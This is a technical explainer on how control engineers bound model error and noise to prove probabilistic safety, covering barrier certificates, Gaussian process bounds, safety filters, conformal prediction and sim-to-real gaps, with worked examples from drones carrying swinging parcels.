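Rounding error can be left out of the noise because it has a known limit. An engineer can treat other parts of the residual in the same way if limits are available for them. The model then has two error terms:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))) + r(k) + w(k)

Here w(k) is true noise with a known distribution. The model error r(k) can take any value in a set R(x(k)), which may be larger at some states, such as those near the floor. Three of the four parts of a residual go into r: the bias, the function of state and input, and the effect of hidden motion. Only the unpredictable part goes into w.

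### Worst case over the error, average over the noise

The first two conditions on the barrier B stay the same. The third must now hold at every safe state x and for every r in R(x):

E[B(f(x, π(x)) + r + w)] ≤ B(x) + c

The average is over w alone. The actual error at each step is in the set, so the condition holds for it whatever its cause. The average growth of B given the whole past is therefore at most c, and the probability of leaving the safe set within N steps is again at most B(x(0)) + cN. The error may be constant, grow toward the edge of the safe set, or depend on the motion of a swinging parcel. In the hovering example, the proof failed because it omitted the term 1.9xm, and the new condition includes this term at its largest value. Only w(k) still has to follow its assumed distribution, given the past and the current error.

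Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, use a stricter condition, with the worst case inside the average:

E[max over r of B(f(x, π(x)) + r + w)] ≤ B(x)

One of their examples is a water tank with random rainfall and a monthly demand known only to lie between two limits. The tank is most likely to run dry if demand is at its upper limit every month, and most likely to overflow if demand is always at its lower limit. If B is at most δ at the start and above Δ in the unsafe set, their theorem bounds the risk of ever entering that set by δ/Δ.

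With the maximum inside the average, r can depend on the noise w of the same step, as if an opponent chose r after seeing w. This version is right if the error can react to the noise within a step. Under their definition of risk over several steps, the opponent also sees all future noise. The one-step condition is then no longer enough, so the theorem also requires B to be concave. A concave function that is at least 1 at both −0.8 and 0.8 is at least 1 everywhere between them, so a drone with limits on both sides would need a separate barrier for each limit. Physical model errors cannot depend on future noise, so an engineer can use the one-step condition without making B concave.

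### The 0.95 loop with a separate error bound

In the loop with factor 0.95 and limit 0.8, suppose that |r| is at most 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If an engineer treats r as additional independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the total variance per step is 0.0029, the long-run standard deviation of x is 0.172, and about 3.5 steps per million violate the limit.

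If r is instead a constant 0.02, x settles around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The limit is 2.5 standard deviations from 0.4, so the chance of a violation is about 0.6% per step, nearly 1,800 times the pooled figure.

| Assumption about the error | Chance of being outside the limit at one step, in the long run |
|---|---|
| Independent noise with standard deviation 0.02 | 0.00035% |
| Anything up to 0.025 times the size of x | up to 0.04% |
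| Anything up to 0.02 | up to 0.6% |
| Anything up to 0.02, chosen with knowledge of future noise | up to 1.2% |

The second row shows the benefit of a state-dependent bound. It allows the same error of 0.02 at the edge of the safe set but almost none near the centre, where the system operates most of the time.

A barrier proof loosens the bound further. With B(x) = (x/0.8)⁴ and a start at zero, pooling model error with noise bounds the risk over 100 steps at 8.7%, while bounding them separately gives 59%. For a constant error of 0.02, summing the risks of the individual steps gives about 31%, which is still an overestimate because violations cluster.

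The separate treatment can also be far too pessimistic about the error. If r oscillates with an amplitude of 0.02 and a period of ten steps, it moves x by only about 0.03, and the risk per step is below one in a million. The proof must still cover a constant r of 0.02, which moves x by 0.4. To certify the pooled figure of 3.5 violations per million steps, the engineer would need to know that |r| is at most 0.004.

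### Unknown parameters

*Probabilities Are Not Enough* applies this separation to linear plants with uncertain parameters, modeling the next state as the nominal prediction plus an "epistemic error" plus noise. It turns the plant into an *interval Markov decision process*, a model with finitely many states and actions in which each transition probability lies in a known interval.

The algorithm divides the safe set into regions. Each action aims at a target region under the nominal model. For every noise sample, the algorithm computes a box containing all the next states that the permitted parameter values could produce. A box that lies entirely inside a region counts toward the lower limit on the probability of moving there, and a box that only overlaps the region counts toward the upper limit. Uncertainty about the parameters enlarges the boxes, which widens the intervals between these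 limits. The algorithm then finds the policy with the highest guaranteed probability of success, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals.

In one benchmark, a drone's mass is known only to be between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The drone must reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. Badings and colleagues set the noise almost to zero to isolate the effect of the mass. The computation used 480 regions and 20,000 noise samples and took about 3 seconds. When the true mass was at either limit, a version that ignored the uncertainty gave false guarantees for 6% of the starting states. The full method's guarantees held for every starting state, even when the mass was well outside the permitted range.

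The number of samples limits how small a certified risk can be. If all N samples give boxes inside the target, the lower limit on the probability is (β/N)^(1/N), where β is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. With 20,000 samples and a β of one in 100 million, this is 99.86% per step, or about 98.3% over 12 steps. Certifying a risk of one in a million would take many more samples, no matter how well the engineer knows the mass.

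The method can also handle errors that are not parameters. In one example, a building has five rooms, and each radiator's output is uncertain by 10%. The temperatures and radiators together have ten states, too many to divide into regions, so the paper analyses each room separately and treats its neighbours' influence as an unknown disturbance, bounded by the largest possible temperature difference, 5°C. The remaining noise must still be independent and have the same distribution at every step.

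The intervals also let the mass change from step to step, although a real mass stays constant. A changing parameter can destabilise a plant that would be stable at any fixed value, as when a child makes a swing go higher by shifting weight at the right moments. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, avoid this by making the parameter an extra state that never changes, like θ in the barrier B(x, θ) described earlier. Their guarantee holds for each permitted value separately, so it needs no probability distribution over the values.

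Their algorithm searches for polynomial certificates, which are easy to check by hand. In one example, a position s changes at each step by the sum of an action between 0 and 0.6, an unknown constant u between −0.25 and −0.125, and noise with a mean of −0.25. The certificate is 0.011s − u − 0.00002. The paper presents it as valid for every action, but with an action of 0.6 the position rises by at least 0.1 per step on average, so the certificate also grows on average and the condition fails. The condition holds for all permitted u only if the action is at most 0.375.

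### Gaussian process bounds as transition intervals

When the engineer does not know the form of the error, a Gaussian process can supply a bound on it. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, verify a plant whose next state is an unknown deterministic function of its current state and action. Noise affects only the measurements. They use a theorem that bounds the distance between the unknown function and the Gaussian process mean, at all states at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

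|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the Gaussian process, and β is a constant. The proof uses σ to set the width of an error band and never treats it as noise drawn at every step.

The method divides the safe set into cells and shrinks each target cell by a margin ε that covers the error band. If the predicted next states from one cell all land inside the shrunken target, the transition has a high guaranteed probability. If any land outside the target enlarged by ε, the lower bound on the transition's probability must be zero.

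The case studies use a square with sides of 8, cells with sides of 0.25, and 1,000 training points for each system. For three linear systems, Jackson and colleagues chose ε = 0.12 and computed bounds on the probability of staying safe for 10 steps. The lower bound was one for many starting cells. For a system that switches between two of these linear systems, the lower bound was also one for some starting cells over 1,000 steps, whatever the switching order. For a nonlinear system whose motion slowly spirals outward, the method could guarantee safety after six steps only for starting points around the centre.

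The margin is hard to choose. Shrinking a cell of width 0.25 by 0.12 on each side leaves a strip only 0.01 wide, so the method can rarely guarantee a move to one particular cell. A smaller margin requires a narrower error band, which holds with less confidence. When Jackson and colleagues reduced ε for one of the linear systems, the guaranteed probability eventually fell to zero almost everywhere.

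For a plant with n states, the transition probability at each step includes a factor of (1 − δ)ⁿ, where δ is the chance that the error band for one state is wrong. Over T steps, these factors multiply to (1 − δ)^(nT), even though the chance needs to be counted only once, because a correct band stays correct at every step. With two states and 1,000 steps, δ must be at most about 5 in a million to keep this factor at 99%. Unlike redrawing the model error at every step, counting the chance of a wrong band repeatedly only makes the guarantee weaker than necessary.

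### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* checks each command from another controller by planning a few seconds ahead. It passes the command on if a safe backup plan would still exist afterwards, and otherwise changes the command as little as possible. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, surround the planned path with a tube that allows for deviations. They compute the tube in two parts:

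- One part contains every deviation that the bounded model error can cause. It holds if the error bound is right, which has probability at least p₁.
- The other part contains the deviation caused by noise with probability at least p₂ at each step.

The sum of the two sets contains the total deviation with probability at least p₁p₂. In the 0.95 loop, the model error contributes up to 0.4. For Gaussian noise, a 98% tube adds 0.37, so the total is 0.77, just within the limit of 0.8. If the engineer knows only the variance of the noise, the paper instead uses Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a tube of 1.13 for the noise alone.

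Wabersich and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that learns to follow a winding path on a narrow road. They used 30 seconds of driving data to compute a 98% tube, which reduced the permitted sideways distance from 1 metre to 0.87 metres. The filter planned 3 seconds ahead. The car left the road in a significant number of learning episodes without the filter, but in none with it. The filter also made learning slightly slower and final performance slightly worse on average.

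The proof is weaker than these results suggest. The bound on the model error comes from a confidence region for the coefficients of a linear model, but the simulated car is nonlinear. As with the parameter covariances that Ljung criticised, more data shrink the region but do not remove the error caused by using a linear model. The error of a linear model also grows without limit as the state grows, so Wabersich and colleagues make what they describe as a practical assumption that it stays bounded outside a large region around the permitted states.

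*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) introduces DRS-gatekeeper, a filter of this type that drops the assumption of a known noise distribution and still provides probabilistic certificates.

### Sets of possible noise distributions

An engineer can also leave r and w together in a single noise term and write a *distributionally robust* proof, in which the barrier condition must hold for every distribution in a chosen set. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) uses barrier certificates of this kind because computing the worst-case probability directly takes too much computation for plants with many states.

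Such a set may contain all Gaussian distributions whose mean and standard deviation lie within given limits. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan show that noise from this family can be written as μ + σv, where v is standard Gaussian noise and μ and σ can take any values within those limits. Letting μ range from −0.02 to 0.02 and fixing σ at 0.05 gives the loop above.

Another common set contains every distribution within a given *Wasserstein distance* of a nominal one. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Shifting all the noise by 0.02 gives a distance of 0.02, so a set of radius 0.02 includes a bias of that size. If L is the steepest slope of B, a radius of δ can raise the expected value of B by up to Lδ per step, the same increase as for a bias of δ.

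A set of distributions covers a state-dependent or persistent error only if the distribution can change from step to step and depend on the past. If the engineer chooses the set's radius to account only for the limited number of independent samples, the radius shrinks toward zero as the data grow, however strongly the real error depends on the state.

*Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) also adapts its guarantee to the type of uncertainty. When the disturbance is unbounded, it requires safety only with probability at least 1 − α.

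### Approximate simulation relations

An *approximate simulation relation* lets an engineer transfer a proof from a model to a plant. It requires that if the plant and model are within ε of each other at one step, they remain within ε at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer finds a lower bound on the probability that the model stays at least ε inside the edge of the safe set, then subtracts the probability that the plant and model have drifted more than ε apart.

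The 0.95 loop shows how ε and δ trade off. Suppose the model has the same noise as the plant but no error r. If the noise takes the same values in both, the gap between them also follows a loop with factor 0.95, driven only by r, so it never exceeds 0.4. This gives ε = 0.4 and δ = 0. A safety proof still requires the model to stay within 0.4, but the model exceeds 0.4 at about 1.2% of steps.

The engineer could instead set ε to zero and try to treat the error as part of the noise. Draws from Gaussian noise with mean 0.02 and Gaussian noise with mean zero can be paired so that they give the same next state about 84% of the time. That leaves δ at about 16% per step, and the guarantee falls to 50% after four steps. A nonzero ε works much better here because the controller keeps reducing the gap, while the probability lost at each step is never recovered.

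### Neural networks and neural certificates

Model error can also be bounded separately from noise when the nominal model is a neural network. Mazouz and colleagues bound the network's predictions on each cell of the safe set but do not account for the difference between the network and the plant. Enlarging each bound by the error set R would account for it.

The barrier can also be a neural network. Mallik and Žikelić note that adding a fixed parameter to the state allows any existing verification tool to be used, which would include tools for neural certificates. But their implementation uses polynomials, and they tested it on random walks.

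Monitoring can reveal an error that a neural certificate did not allow for. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) tests monitors on 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates, each with a reference setting and three strengths of disturbance, such as gusts acting on a pendulum. The monitors raise an alarm when a running score, called wealth, reaches 20. In monitors of this kind, wealth starts at 1 and does not grow on average while the certificate's condition holds, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An alarm is good evidence against the certificate, but the absence of one does not provide the bound on r that a proof needs.

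### Where the error bound comes from

All these proofs depend on the set R. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) objects that most work on robust safety assumes known limits on the disturbance, which are "uncommon in practice" and make controllers too cautious. It instead treats disturbances as random and possibly unbounded. This approach suits sensor noise and state estimates better than it suits a wrong thrust coefficient.

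The best bounds on model error come from knowledge of the machine. Weighing a parcel puts a bound on its mass, and a manufacturer can specify a radiator's tolerance. Aerodynamic forces usually have no such figure, so engineers estimate a bound from data and an assumption about how quickly the error changes.

One such assumption is a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest rate at which the error can change with the state. If the constant is 0.1 and the nearest measurement is 10 cm away, the error can differ from the measured value by at most 1 cm. Jackson and colleagues instead assume a limit on a *function norm*, which measures how large and irregular a function is according to the chosen kernel. In both cases, measurements can show that the assumed number is too small if they change faster than it allows, but they cannot show that it is large enough, because the function may change abruptly between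 them. Shi and colleagues' drone encountered such a change when it flew over the edge of a table.

The constant β in the Gaussian process bound depends on the function's norm and on how much the data can reveal about the function. Scampicchio and colleagues note that these quantities are usually unknown and that engineers typically choose β heuristically. They add that a function drawn from a Gaussian process generally has no finite norm of the kind the bound requires. An engineer who assumes the error is such a draw therefore needs a different theorem.

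A bound may also hold only for the inputs that the engineer tested. *Controllers for Amplitude Limited Model Error Models* (Glad, Helmersson and colleagues, 2005) bounds the size of the residual by a constant plus β times the size of the input, and requires the controller to keep the input within the tested range. The guarantee requires γβ < 1, where γ is a similar bound on how strongly the nominal loop responds to the residual. In the paper's example, requiring stronger disturbance rejection pushes γ toward 1, so the model must be more accurate.

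A bound that grows with the input reveals the failure in the earlier example, where the plant responded 10% more strongly than its model. With the bound |r| ≤ 0.1|u| and the controller u = −1.9x, the next deviation can be as large as 0.9|x| + 0.19|x| = 1.09|x|. In the worst case the deviation grows by 9% per step, so safety cannot be proved with this bound.

A new controller may also visit states that are rare in the training data. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) studies a drone that learns to land faster and faster. Its first bound on the average squared error depends on how much more often the new trajectory visits a state than the training data does. The bound is proportional to the largest such ratio, so if that ratio is ten, the bound is ten times as large as it would be if the two matched. The second bound uses Lipschitz constants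 and the distance to the nearest training data.

In the experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced both bounds with a multiple of the predicted standard deviation, using 0.5 for a pendulum in wind and 1 for the landing drone. The simulated drone learned to land faster while keeping its touchdown speed below 1 m/s. But a Gaussian error would stay within those multiples only 38% and 68% of the time at any one state, so the simulation's success does not validate the bound.

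Hidden motion causes a further problem for bounds learned from data. The theorem that Jackson and colleagues use allows measurement noise with any bounded distribution, but the noise must have zero mean given the earlier noise. Scampicchio and colleagues describe the standard Gaussian process model, which assumes independent Gaussian noise. The pull of a swinging parcel meets neither condition. A drone that takes 500 measurements per second records 100 residuals in 0.2 seconds, a tenth of the swing period of a parcel on a 1-metre cable. Averaging these residuals reduces independent measurement noise of 5 mm to 0.5 mm. But if the pull shifts all 100 residuals by 5 mm, the average also shifts by 5 mm, ten times the error expected from independent noise.

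We can bound this parcel's sideways pull using mechanics, without statistics. If the drone is heavy and flies steadily, and the parcel never swings above the horizontal, the sideways pull is at most 1.5 times the parcel's weight, or about 4.4 N for 300 grams. A proof can use this limit at any phase of the swing, but it must then allow for the parcel pulling outward with full force at every step.

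## Guarantees taken from whole runs of the real system

A proof that allows for a parcel pulling outward with full force at every step is valid but very conservative, because no real parcel does this. An engineer who can fly the drone many times can instead treat each complete flight as one random draw and record how it went.

### A run as one draw

Suppose each test flight lasts one minute and starts with the parcel at a random angle and speed. After the release, that starting angle and speed may fully determine the parcel's pull. The pull may also be biased, depend on the state and persist for many steps. A count of safe flights is still valid, because each flight's outcome already includes the combined effect of all its errors.

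*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which the plant has no noise, the model error is a fixed function of state and input, and all randomness comes from the starting state.

The runs must be *exchangeable*, meaning every order of the same runs is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but flights with a steadily ageing battery are not. The plant must also be reset before each run. Brogat-Motte and colleagues formally assume that this is possible in their learning method. They note that drones can usually be reset during training, while a batch chemical reactor often can't be once irreversible reactions have begun.

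An error that stays the same in every run, such as extra thrust from one drone's propellers, does not invalidate the guarantee if the engineer makes claims only about the drone tested. For claims about a fleet, a hundred flights with each of ten drones provide only ten samples of the propeller error.

### How many runs a small risk takes

If a fraction p of runs end in a violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires about 3/p runs without a violation. This formula gave 299 flights for a 1% risk in the slung-load test. At one minute per run, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a violation, or about 500 hours of flying. Showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million runs, or more than five years of continuous flight.

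Each failure raises the number of runs required. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) models the probability of a safe run, after N runs with k failures, as a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. For k = 0 this gives the formula above. With one failure, about 47,000 runs are needed to demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good enough would invalidate the confidence level.

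More measurements per run do not strengthen the guarantee. A controller that acts 500 times a second takes 30,000 steps in a one-minute flight, but the flight still counts as one run. A one-minute test supports claims only about the first minute.

### Ranking the errors of past runs

Counting failures shows how often the machine fails but gives the controller no information it can use. *Conformal prediction*, which Pan and colleagues applied to recent errors during a flight, can bound the model error over a whole run. The engineer gives each run a score, such as the largest difference between the model's prediction and the plant's motion at any step, and sorts the scores of K calibration runs. If the next run is exchangeable with these, its score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 possible ranks. The score is therefore at most the p-th smallest calibration score with probability at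 least p/(K + 1).

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the scores from K runs from smallest to largest and takes the bound from rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the permitted failure probability. For a 99.9% bound with 999 runs, this is rank 999, the largest score. With 998 runs the formula still gives rank 999, which does not exist, so the bound is infinite. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) gives the minimum number of runs as (1 − δ)/δ.

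Ten runs of 1,000 steps each can guarantee an error bound for a new run with probability at most 10/11, or about 91%. An engineer who ranks all 10,000 residuals as if they were exchangeable would claim 99.99%. If each run has its own constant bias and no noise, the 10,000 residuals take only ten different values. An eleventh run has a 1 in 11 chance of having a larger bias than all ten, and if it does, its error exceeds the bound at every step.

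Separate bounds for each step are valid, but combining them into a guarantee for the whole run requires many runs. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that prediction errors can be arbitrarily correlated across steps, so the failure probabilities of the steps must be added. For a 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps, each step then needs a 99.999% bound, which takes 99,999 runs. Ranking the runs by their largest error gives the same 99% guarantee with 99 runs.

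In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) use the largest error to bound where a machine can go. They train a neural network to predict an entire run from its starting state, compute all the paths the network can predict from the permitted starts, and widen this set by the conformal bound. Each state at each time step has its own weight in the score, so that errors in position and velocity are comparable. Training on the average squared error can leave a few runs with very large errors, which would make the bound wide, so they train the network to minimise a high quantile of the score instead.

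### What the probability averages over

The 99.9% probability is an average over the new run and all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The share of future runs within the bound can be lower for the one set actually collected. Hashemi and colleagues note that this share follows a Beta distribution. With 999 runs and the largest score as the bound, there is a 37% chance that the bound covers less than 99.9% of future runs. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 2,995 runs, the same number needed to show by counting that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

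The guaranteed probability is also an average over starting conditions. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, rank runs by the largest error in the estimated state. They state that these errors may depend on the state and the past, but that the guarantee is not conditional on a particular state or trajectory. If one flight in ten starts with a violent swing, a 90% guarantee can hold even if the bound fails on all of those flights.

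Computing these scores requires the true state, which the controller does not have. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore limit their method to cases where full-state data are available for calibration. For a slung load, cameras in a test hall could provide such data, but the guarantee would then cover only flights like those in the hall. The scores also cover only the sampled moments, so Jahanshahi and Chen must assume a limit on how fast the error can grow between samples.

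### Measured gaps between simulator and machine

Thirty thousand runs are easy to do in a simulator, but the resulting guarantee covers only the simulator. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure how far the real machine departs from the simulator and then add that difference to the simulation. They tested this on the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory of small wheeled robots, and on a four-legged robot. They modeled both as a simple vehicle with a position and a heading.

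Each sample came from sending the robot to a random position, giving it a random command and comparing its next state with the model's prediction. The largest of N differences is the measured gap. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the difference in a new sample from the same procedure is within this gap with probability at least 1 − ε. For the Robotarium, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198, in a measure that combines position and heading, for a probability of at least 99.5% with 95% confidence. A check against 2,400 samples agreed with this. For the four-legged robot, 100 samples supported a probability of at least 97%.

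Akella and colleagues then simulated the vehicle with an added disturbance up to the size of the gap. They adjusted each controller until 300 random simulated runs supported a 99% probability of success with 95% confidence. Without further tuning, the controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the real Robotarium and all 10 runs on the real four-legged robot.

These results show that the procedure produces good controllers, but the 99% figure does not apply to the machines. The measured gap applies to a single model step, and a simulated run could last 200 steps. If the actual gap can exceed the measured one 0.5% of the time at each step, the permitted failure probabilities add up to 100% over 200 steps. The samples also came from random driving, while the final controller may reach other states and give other commands.

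The simulation also draws the disturbance independently at every step from a uniform distribution, so it again treats a persistent error as independent noise. In the 0.95 loop, a constant error as large as the gap would move x by nearly 11 times the standard deviation of x in such a simulation. Recording the largest gap in each complete run and allowing any error up to that size would avoid both problems, but a 99.5% bound would then require at least 199 full runs on the machine.

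Each hardware test is a whole run, so the tests bound the failure rate directly. At 95% confidence, 40 successes with no failures rule out failure rates above 7%, and 10 rule out rates above 26%.

A gap measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that its method could distinguish between environments by their gaps. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) learns the gap between a mathematical model and a high-fidelity simulator as a function of state and input, so its result applies to a real machine only if the simulator closely resembles reality.

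### A safety filter added after the tests

Hsu and Tsukamoto put the conformal bound into a barrier condition, so the controller guards against every model error up to that size. The errors can therefore be biased or persistent, as in other proofs that bound model error separately. But Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that the scores of the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, even though they allow different controllers in different runs. This assumption may fail because the bound changes the controller, and the new controller can change the errors.

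Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which this makes every run unsafe. The model is x′ = u, but the plant follows x′ = −(1 + x)u, where x′ is the rate of change of x, so the model gets the direction of the input's effect wrong. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and each run starts at a random x between 0 and 1. During calibration, the controller always applies u = −0.3, which makes x rise, so every run is safe. In 90% of these two-second runs, the model error never exceeds 1.34.

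The engineer now adds a filter that uses 1.34 as its margin. To keep x from falling below zero in the model, the filter raises the command to at least 1.34 − 0.5x. In the plant, the larger command pushes x down, and even a run that starts at x = 1 leaves the safe set after about 0.6 seconds. It also increases the model error, which exceeds 1.34 in every run.

The safest approach is to finish the controller first and then test it again with the safety filter in place. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* certifies the combined controller from new runs, with starting states drawn from the conditions in which it will be used. Any later change to the controller requires another full set of runs.

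### Recalibrating after each change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues alternate between calibration and redesign, and add an allowance for the effect of the next change. If the current margin is r and the runs under the current controller give a conformal bound q, the new margin r⁺ must satisfy

r⁺ ≥ q + κ|r⁺ − r|

Here κ bounds how much the largest model error in a run can change per unit change in the margin. For r = 2, q = 1.5 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid new margin is about 1.62. Using 1.5 would ignore the errors that the new controller might cause.

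The test used a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles. It had 20 rounds, each with 200 calibration runs. The target was for the model error to stay within the margin in 90% of runs.

| Method | Final margin | Runs with the error within the margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated every round, no allowance | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
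| Recalibrated every round, with allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The old calibration gave a false bound on the error, but it caused no collisions, because an error above the margin does not always push the vehicle toward an obstacle. In a pendulum test, the error stayed within the margin from a single calibration in 98% of runs. Changing the controller therefore doesn't always do harm, but the engineer needs new runs to find out whether it has.

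A larger margin is not always more cautious. In a simulated quadrotor test, larger margins made the drone stop abruptly in front of areas that the filter had closed off, and these stops increased the difference between the model and the simulated drone.

The allowance, unlike counting runs, requires assuming limits on how sharply the plant, the model and the controller respond to changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive κ from these limits, and its value grows exponentially with the length of the run. For long runs, they suggest estimating part of κ from data, which somewhat lowers the confidence of the guarantee. Their proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below 1/3. The maze test met this condition with κ = 0.3, but the quadrotor and pendulum tests did not, with κ = 0.6 and 0.8.

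Their guarantee holds for the calibration set actually collected, with 95% confidence in the maze. Their formula is simple but conservative. With 200 runs and a 90% target, it selects the 198th smallest score, whereas the averaged guarantee would use the 181st. A 99.9% target would require about 1.5 million runs per round, compared with 2,995 for the exact Beta calculation. The confidence applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds, the 5% chances of an unlucky calibration set add up to 100%, so the method doesn't guarantee that all 20 margins are valid.

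### Allowances for a changed environment

People near the machine can also react to a new controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. Recordings of people crossing when the car is slow are not exchangeable with what they do when it accelerates. The method again recalibrates after each change and adds an allowance, this time based on a limit on how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond to the car. It also has to start from a plan that is already safe, such as one that keeps a very large distance from the pedestrian.

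*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a controller known to be safe and limits how much more likely any behavior can be under the new controller than under the old one. If no run is more than twice as likely under the new controller, a failure rate of 1% can rise to at most 2%. The bound is a setting, so the engineer doesn't have to estimate how far the distribution has shifted, which is difficult when there are many states. The approach suits controllers that choose actions partly at random, because two different deterministic controllers can produce runs that are impossible under each other, which makes the ratio of probabilities unbounded.

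Hashemi and colleagues allow for any shift up to a chosen size τ. One of their measures of shift is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. For a 99% bound, allowing a shift of 0.5% raises the minimum number of calibration runs from about 100 to about 200, and allowing 0.9% raises it to about 1,000. At 1%, no number of runs gives a finite bound. If one real flight in a hundred meets a kind of gust that never occurred in the calibration runs, the shift is at least 1%, and the errors on those flights could be of any size.
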